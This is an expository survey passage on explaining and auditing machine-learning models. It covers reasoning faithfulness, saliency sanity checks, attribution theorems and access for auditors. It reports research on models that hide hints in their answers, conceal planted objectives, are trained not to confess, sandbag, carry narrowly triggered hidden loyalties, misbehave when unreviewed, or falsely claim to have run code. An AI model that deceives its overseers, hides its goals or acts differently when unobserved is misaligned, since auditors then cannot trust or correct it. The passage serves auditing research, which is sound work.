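A language model can explain its answer on request, or write out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning written first can affect the answer, because each new token depends on the text before it, but an explanation written afterwards cannot, and may only resemble what a person would write. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although it had combined the sum's last digit with an estimate of its size.

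In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the written reasoning of 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

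In Young's study, models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, as classified by a language model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but hints about a supposed earlier choice only 35.5% of the time. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit.

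These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the judge. A model might mention the professor, claim to work out the answer independently, and then choose the professor's answer. The phrase search would count that as faithful, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, and Young ran each version of a question only once, although with settings meant to reduce such variation.

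Which text the user sees also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, which could also explain the omission. Either way, a user who cannot see the reasoning will usually not learn about the hint. For language models, the ladder therefore needs another step for access to the written reasoning.

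Mentioning a hint is a narrow test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed other language models a question, the tested model's answer and a related question, and had them predict the second answer with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

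gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

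Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve.

Larger models explain themselves better in some tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so this trend must soon level off. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones, and Young found almost no relationship. Size may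 therefore help weak models most.

An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour is useful to an applicant or an auditor, but it may not describe how the model computes its output. Somebody who wrongly believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one would still correctly predict that it answers 95.

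## Whether explanations are true of the base model

A convincing appearance is even weaker evidence of a faithful explanation than correct predictions are. A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right, but a method that ignored the classifier and highlighted whatever object was there would produce an equally convincing one.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that works even when nobody knows the correct explanation. The tester makes a saliency map for a trained classifier, replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers so that it can no longer recognise anything, and makes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the original map did not depend on what the classifier had learned, so it cannot explain the classifier's answer or help an engineer find a fault in the classifier.

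"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling the weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and that distance does not depend on the weights. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background therefore shows up in the map of any network, and a person could easily see the digit's shape and miss that the signs of the scores are now random.

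In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new pictures. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, but its guided backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of each digit.

Some of the maps that failed closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. This can happen, for example, in a network with a single convolutional layer, because the gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on, and that pattern differs between an edge and the uniform areas around it.

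The test has critics. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raised two further objections. Scrambling only the upper layers leaves many activation patterns nearly intact, so a good map should stay partly the same. A method can also do well on the test by adding noise to its maps, because noisy maps rarely resemble each other.

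Neither objection makes an unchanged map informative. If a fully scrambled network gives the same map, the map cannot show what the trained network does differently. But passing the test proves little, because a procedure that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image classifier, found that scrambling changed the maps a great deal, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees, which the test cannot establish.

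### The same test on language models

Researchers have since applied the test to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into features that people can name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model read the texts that activated each feature most and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

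For the largest model in the study, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a high score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. A control version that gave a word a new random code each time it occurred scored close to chance.

However, most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe accurately, and the description may even be true of a random network, because the network still passes on information about the words it receives. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every result with a randomised model and measuring how abstract the features are.

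*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to most other methods. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for an early language model, BERT, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, probably because the activations still carried traces of the words.

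The paper's first remedy is to repeat each analysis on randomised networks and count only effects larger than those found there. For classifiers trained on activations, this removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. But the paper calls this a "low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Experiments on a model's internals can have this problem too. If either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, switching one off doesn't change the answer, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the pathway plays no part.

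*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes treating an explanation as a scientific hypothesis, which should predict when a model will fail and which changes would alter its behaviour. A heat map with no stated prediction fails this standard, but the snow explanation of the husky classifier meets it, because anyone can photograph a husky in snow and check how the classifier labels it.

### When methods disagree

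Two explanations of the same output can conflict, which may suggest that at least one is false. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had received two explanations of a refused loan, with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

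Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. For a classifier of news articles, they listed each method's 11 highest-ranked words. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked large patches of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

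Some of this disagreement is harmless, as a linear model shows:

s = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5

Suppose a model computes the score 3x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The gradients are 3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in x₁ affects the score more than an equal change in x₂, but x₂ contributes more to the score of 8. In a linear model, SmoothGrad always equals the plain gradient, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero always equals the gradient times the input. Krishna and colleagues found the same two pairs in data about criminal defendants, where methods within each pair agreed strongly and methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

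The disagreement does harm when people do not know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people from universities and companies, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

One response was to change the base model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. This might reduce confusion for analysts, but two methods can agree on scores that are misleading in the same way.

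*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that part of the conflict is unavoidable when features rise and fall together, such as a person's income and the tax she pays. Two training runs on the same data can give equally accurate models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on tax. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. No ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable if ties are not allowed. The argument takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it.

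The purpose of the explanation determines which demand to drop. A refused applicant wants to know about the model used to refuse her, so she needs a faithful ranking and can ignore how a retrained model would behave. An economist who wants to learn from the model whether income or tax better predicts repayment should worry if the ranking changes with each training run. The economist could combine many models or report that the data cannot separate the two features.

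### What attributions reveal about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would respond to a change in the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that many popular attribution methods cannot support such predictions in general.

The theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

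The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For each model in the class, there must be others that behave the same way near the input but follow many different piecewise linear shapes further away. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the region of interest, as a black image or a set of training examples usually does.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature, x. For the input x = 2 and the baseline x = 0, the only score for x that satisfies completeness is the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

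| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score for x | If x rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output stays the same |

Someone who sees only the score of 2 cannot tell whether raising x would help, harm or do nothing. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. The function max(x, 1) matches the first model for every x above 1, but its score is 1 instead of 2 because its output at the baseline is 1.

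The general result applies to any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. The rule's accuracy on the rising model it handles worst and its accuracy on the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss that ignores the attribution already achieves.

This is a worst case, and typical models might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of 1 and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution has the wrong sign whenever *a* lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in about 31% of cases.

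They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and used explanation methods to judge, for each feature, whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result may have little bearing on how people use heat maps, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature and people look at whole regions.

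The scores can be true even though the theorem holds. In all three rows of the table, the score correctly measures the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0, but it would be a mistake to read it as a prediction about values just above 2. The refused loan applicant could make the same mistake. Her income has a Shapley value of −7 relative to the average applicant, which correctly reflects that she earns less than average, but she could wrongly conclude that earning more would lower her score, when it would raise it.

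Narrower questions have reliable answers. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, and for a linear model it describes changes of any size. People can also test a specific change by running the model on the changed input. If the applicant wants to know whether 3,000 dollars more income would have led to approval, the bank can find out with a single query by resubmitting her application with the higher income.

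Broader questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a 5% change to the values of ten pixels, where a hospital's watermark appears on an X-ray, can alter the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random queries would detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time and never give a false positive. This detection rate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, because the queries could otherwise miss a narrow spike. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features. An attribution can still help someone choose which few features to query, as long as they then make the queries.

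### Explanations with a guarantee

A verified explanation combines an explanation with the kind of proof used to show that a network is robust. The explanation is a set of features, and the proof guarantees that if these stay fixed, the prediction stays the same however the other features change within a limit ε.

Suppose each figure in the refused application may change by up to 1,000 dollars, so ε = 0.1 in the loan model's units. The bank approves applicants whose income exceeds 1.4 times their debt. If debt stays at 30,000 dollars, approval requires an income above 42,000 dollars, but income can rise only to 41,000, so the refusal stands. If income stays at 40,000, reducing debt to 29,000 is not enough for approval. But if both can change, an income of 41,000 and a debt of 29,000 lead to approval. Fixing either feature guarantees the refusal, so "debt" and "income" are both verified explanations,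 and neither contains an unnecessary feature. With a limit of 500 dollars, the refusal would stand even if both figures changed, so the explanation would be empty.

A prediction can have more than one guaranteed explanation. Programs usually test the features one at a time, and which explanation they find depends on the order. If the program starts with income, it proves that income can vary, then finds that debt cannot vary at the same time, and reports debt. If it starts with debt, it reports income.

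For a large network, each test is a difficult verification problem that may run out of time. Earlier methods simply added a feature to the explanation when this happened. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate the features into three groups instead:

- Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can vary.
- Counterfactuals are features for which it has found a change that alters the prediction, usually in combination with changes to other features.
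- Unknowns are features for which it ran out of time.

In later tests, their program lets the unknowns vary along with the invariants, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the prediction. It also reuses work from earlier proofs and looks for such changes by adjusting only the newest feature.

On networks with about 100 activations, the program took an average of 14 to 48 seconds per image, up to 16 times faster than a previous method. The largest network had 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters, and was trained to be easier to verify. For pictures of handwritten digits, the old definition took about four hours per image and produced explanations of 452 pixels out of 784, all included because the verifier ran out of time. The new definition took 74 minutes and gave 457 pixels, about 207 of them counterfactuals and the rest unknowns. These averages cover only three images.

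De Palma and colleagues show a digit whose counterfactual pixels suggest how it could turn into another digit, which a person can understand at a glance. But the full guarantee requires holding more than half of the pixels fixed. It covers only limited changes, in this example up to a quarter of the range from black to white per pixel, and does not describe how the network uses the fixed pixels.

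Wang and colleagues argue that absolute guarantees make explanations long because they must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. They instead look for a small set of features that makes the same decision likely when the other features take realistic values. If *E* is the average output over those values, *T* is the threshold for a positive decision and *U* is the highest possible output, then

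probability of the same decision > (E − T) / (U − T)

For example, if the average output is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, the decision stays the same in more than 80% of realistic cases. A slightly weaker guarantee can make the explanation much simpler. But the guarantee depends on a second model that estimates which values are realistic, and if that model is wrong, the guarantee may be too.

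### Proving that the bank followed the procedure

A verifier needs the network's weights, which a bank or its vendor may want to keep secret. If the weights are secret, a rejected applicant has to trust that the explanation came from the model the bank used. The bank has a reason to cheat, because she could use an accurate explanation as evidence of discrimination. It could explain a different model from the one it used, or pick settings for LIME that make the decision look harmless.

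*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this kind of cheating with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string that the bank publishes in advance. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later substitute other weights without being caught. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret numbers was correct without revealing the numbers. With each decision, the bank sends the applicant the prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

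LIME depends on random samples, so a dishonest bank could keep redrawing them until it liked the result. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number, the applicant supplies another, and their sum determines the samples. Repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting linear surrogate inside a proof would be slow, so the proof shows only that the bank's surrogate is close to the best possible one, which is much quicker to check.

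Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The bank's side took at most about 1.5 minutes per explanation, and the applicant's side took at most 0.12 seconds to check a proof of about 13 kilobytes. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times are little guide to how long a large model would take.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but LIME's explanation may still describe that model poorly. Developers can also build models that mislead explanation methods, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof does not prevent this. Even if the bank is honest, correctly calculated scores can fail to show how features interact, as they did for the model f = 2a + b + 4ac.

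## Whether internal access reveals more than queries

ExpProof lets a bank keep its model's weights secret while proving that it ran an agreed procedure. A regulator could demand the weights instead, but this would be worth the trouble only if internal access exposed faults that test applications would miss. Researchers disagree about how often it does.

### The argument for opening the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that outside auditors usually had only query access to leading AI systems. Queries can reveal a fault, but they cannot by themselves show that no untried input would trigger one. An auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the auditor's tests can train the model to pass them without removing the fault.

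An auditor with access to a model's gradients can search directly for inputs that make the model fail, as the makers of the printed turtle did. With access to its activations, she can look for the concepts the model represents. If she can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), she may bring out abilities that the developer's safety training only suppressed.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' political views. With only queries, she can collect answers and look for pandering, but with access to activations she could also try to train a classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier could do this, that would be strong evidence against pandering, because the model would lack the information it needs to pander. An auditor will rarely get this result, however. Activations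 carry traces of the words in the prompt, even in a network with random weights, so a classifier can often detect a user's politics whether or not the model's answer depends on them.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. For instance, an auditor who knows that a bank trained its model on unfair refusals can test whether the model repeats them. To limit leaks, developers could run the auditors' programs on their own servers without releasing the weights, or host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors.

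Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access. Queries test the finished system directly, whereas its code or training data may not settle how it behaves. The same tests also work after the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. To decide how much further access an auditor needs, they propose treating an audit as a statistical test. For example, if the law presumes that a bank complies and allows a 5% chance of a false accusation, statisticians can work out what evidence the regulator must collect.

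These positions are compatible, since a minimum can be insufficient. How much internal access adds is a question for experiments.

### Small networks with known contents

Liu and Yang compared internal access with queries directly, using simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. After testing whether GPT-6 Astra could read a network's raw weights unaided, they gave it a tool that runs short programs. In one version the programs could use the weights, and in the other they could only request predictions. Most of the networks had 20 inputs and a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high.

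With the calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. Twelve of those runs used queries alone. On the two network sizes that Astra studied both with and without access to the weights, its estimates of the relationship's strength were 0.97 to 1.08 times the true value with access and 0.97 to 1.10 times without it. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

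Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as can happen when families take dying patients home. Astra found this group in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three with only queries. On a network trained on correct records, one run with the weights raised a false alarm, while none of the query-only runs did. Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and it was the task Astra did worst. When Astra tried to raise the predicted risk for this group alone, it also changed the predictions for everyone else.

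Unsurprisingly, the weights added little. An auditor who can run a small network as often as she likes can measure the function it computes, and the weights only give her another way to work out the same function.

In the reverse condition, where a reader has the weights but no tools to compute with them, access reveals much less. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as text and without tools. One classifier sorted satellite pictures into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described its images as photographs of animals. Another was trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, whose ten classes are vehicles and animals, but Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them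 in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. These are mostly single runs with one model, but they suggest that Claude filled gaps in its reading with what it remembered about public datasets.

### Finding planted flaws in stroke models

Models trained on real patients contain noise and irregularities that make a planted flaw harder to recognise. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a stroke trial in the 1990s with 19,435 patients. They trained eight models to predict death or dependency from 25 facts about each patient, using logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and sums of curves like those in the pneumonia model. They then made three flawed copies of each:

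- One copy predicted too low a risk for a particular group, such as patients over a certain age with a certain symptom.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- One had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The flaws were large. Liu and Yang subtracted 1 from the chosen group's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome), which turns a predicted risk of 40% into about 20%.

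Astra audited each of the 32 models three times using only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs that had one, and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures were on the same model, which had the weakest reversal. Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. On average, these surrogates explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler formula. But they typically had 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in. For the two unflawed neural networks, giving Astra the weights raised the share of variation explained only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

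The reports contained many other supposed problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of those that failed described something real but smaller than the test required, usually a tiny step in a model built from decision trees. About 15% of those 1,089 described something the program did not find in the model at all. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models, so a hospital that trusted its reports would have looked for faults in nearly every model.

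Liu and Yang wrote a program for the same task, which also used queries and found all 24 planted flaws. They wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of risk factors. But Astra's prompt also specified the three kinds of flaw. The experiment therefore shows that queries can find flaws of a kind specified in advance, but leaves open how well Astra would do without being told what to look for.

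Describing a model accurately also did not mean learning about strokes. Of the 601 unexpected relationships Astra listed in the unflawed models, 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Language models that hide a behaviour

The results of a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025 seem to favour internal access. They built the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed errors in reward models and hid the reason, which researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been altered. The three teams with both the weights and the training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only query access, failed.

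The game cannot show which kind of access made the difference, because the fourth team lacked both. Later audits of the same model suggest that the training data mattered a great deal, since auditors who could search it gained nothing from explanations of the activations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game about models that deliberately underperform. In both games, people who have learned the answer cannot play again, so one game does not give a detection rate.

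In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers want. Each of their 56 target models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, defending the dignity of inanimate objects or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. Further training, in a weaker and a stronger form, taught them not to confess.

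The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and had ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess captured the behaviour. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% and required no internal access. With this tool, another language model writes many different openings, and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. It worked best on models trained on documents, probably because they tended to continue in the style of those documents.

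Internal tools helped only on some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool pushed the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. This happened because the target began to confess to faults it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

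In some cases, internal evidence led the investigator towards the right answer. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With the text-continuation tool, it discovered this in 15 of 16.

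These comparisons do not isolate the effect of access either. Several of the internal tools read activations from the same 50 general questions, while the best query tools used a second model to write varied prompts. A sparse autoencoder cannot show features for a topic that no prompt raises. The query tools also required more freedom than many chat services give their users, such as the ability to drop the chat format or write the start of the model's answer.

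Better internal tools have since closed much of the gap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version of the honesty tool that found about 83% to 91% of the behaviours in models trained on documents. On the same models, the original had found 35% to 39% and the best query tool 83% to 87%. Both versions of the honesty tool had the same access to the model, so the improvement came from how researchers built and used them.

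Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used deeper access to the model by adding weights to it. They made hundreds of copies of a language model, trained a known behaviour into each, and then trained one small set of extra weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. When they added these weights to the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text continuation, which would make it nearly as successful as the extra weights. A replica of the model from Marks's game revealed 16 of its 52 preferences with the extra weights, compared with 2 without them. The model had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. It still never stated the objective behind those preferences.

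Neither internal access nor queries helped much on AuditBench's hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. None of the original tools improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Auditors can also treat internal evidence as more informative than it is. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 policy passages, using either notes on the text or internal evidence about how another model processed it. Reports with internal evidence cited 10.13 items on average, versus 3.87 for those with notes, but reviewers found their claims less well supported by the passage. When Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from the wrong passage, the reports still cited 9.65 items on average. This is a harsh test because another model's activations have little to do with what a policy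 requires, and a stronger auditor might have noticed the switch.

### Bias that a simple query test missed

Researchers planted all the faults described so far. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) looked for gender and racial bias in ordinary language models. In one task, the models judged whether loan applicants were good or bad credit risks.

The usual query test changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the outputs. Cyberey and colleagues instead removed gender from the application and changed it inside the model. From the activations on texts with gendered language, they calculated a direction v that runs from masculine to feminine. They then replaced the activations h for each application with

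h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1, and ρ measures how far the activations already lie in that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ brings them to a neutral point. A negative λ then moves them towards the masculine end, and a positive λ towards the feminine end. Cyberey and colleagues varied λ from −1 to 1, recorded the probability of a "bad" rating at each value, and fitted a straight line. They used the line's slope as their estimate of bias, which applies the idea behind TCAV.

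Changing the stated gender made almost no difference for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Men's probability of a bad rating was 0.69 percentage points higher than women's. The internal test gave a slope of 5.11 points, also to men's disadvantage. To check whether the larger figure was relevant to real applications, Cyberey and colleagues queried the model again, this time comparing first names that American parents give almost only to girls with those they give almost only to boys. The difference was now 4.26 points. For a model adapted to finance, the stated gender had suggested a bias against women, while both the internal test and the names showed one against men.

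The internal test found a real bias that the simple query test had missed. A better query, using names, then gave nearly the same estimate, so an auditor without internal access could also have found the bias if she had thought of using them. With the internal test, the auditor depended less on finding the right words, but she still had to decide to look for gender.

The evidence is weaker in a second task, where models decided whether to convict a defendant from a short transcript of the defendant's speech. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the internal test suggested a strong bias against black defendants, with a slope of 19.66 points. Using a direction calculated from other texts gave a slope of only 4.62. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted black defendants 14.70 points less often than white ones. Cyberey and colleagues see such reversals as a reason to distrust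 queries, and their internal estimates did agree on the direction of the bias. But adding λv may produce activations that no transcript would produce. In that case, the slope shows how the model could use information about race. No query test in this task confirmed that the model does so to that extent.

### What queries can search

The number of inputs an auditor would have to try helps explain the mixed results. The stroke models have 25 input variables, most of them yes-or-no facts. There are only 2,625 ways to choose one, two or three of them, so a program can examine every combination, even with several cut-offs for age and blood pressure. The planted groups were also large, covering 6% to 13% of patients. A random sample of 100 patients has about a 0.2% chance of missing a group that covers 6%.

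Queries can miss misbehaviour that has a narrow trigger. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and trying them all would take about 32 years at a million queries per second. Queries work much better when the trigger is a topic the auditor might think of, or when the behaviour appears in ordinary replies. AuditBench's investigator reliably recognised flattery through chat alone. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a planted behaviour with a narrow trigger largely escaped query audits.

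Internal access alone may not reveal a behaviour whose trigger is absent from the prompt, since the activations may contain no sign of it. Weight Oracles read the weights instead, but so far only in very small networks. Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can.

Letting auditors train the model may be more practical. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five language models that misbehave only when their instructions imply that nobody will review their answers. One, for example, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of query attack produced the bad behaviour about as often in these models as in harmless versions.

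Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, while allowing only 5% of its parameters to change. In all five cases, the model that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly after this training than the harmless version did. The restriction is essential. With all parameters free, any model can learn the behaviour from the examples, and with too few, none can. Kane and colleagues measure the result as

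recovered share = score with few parameters / score with all parameters

They also applied the method to a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run, but other researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the adjustable parameters free, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about code, and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had failed to find.

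This is useful evidence that training access can reveal what ordinary queries miss. A vendor could in principle offer this access without releasing the weights, since some companies already sell fine-tuning as a service. But the auditor must specify the behaviour before she can collect examples of it. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, where the auditor would have to choose which of many possible behaviours to test.

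## Whether explanations help people check a model

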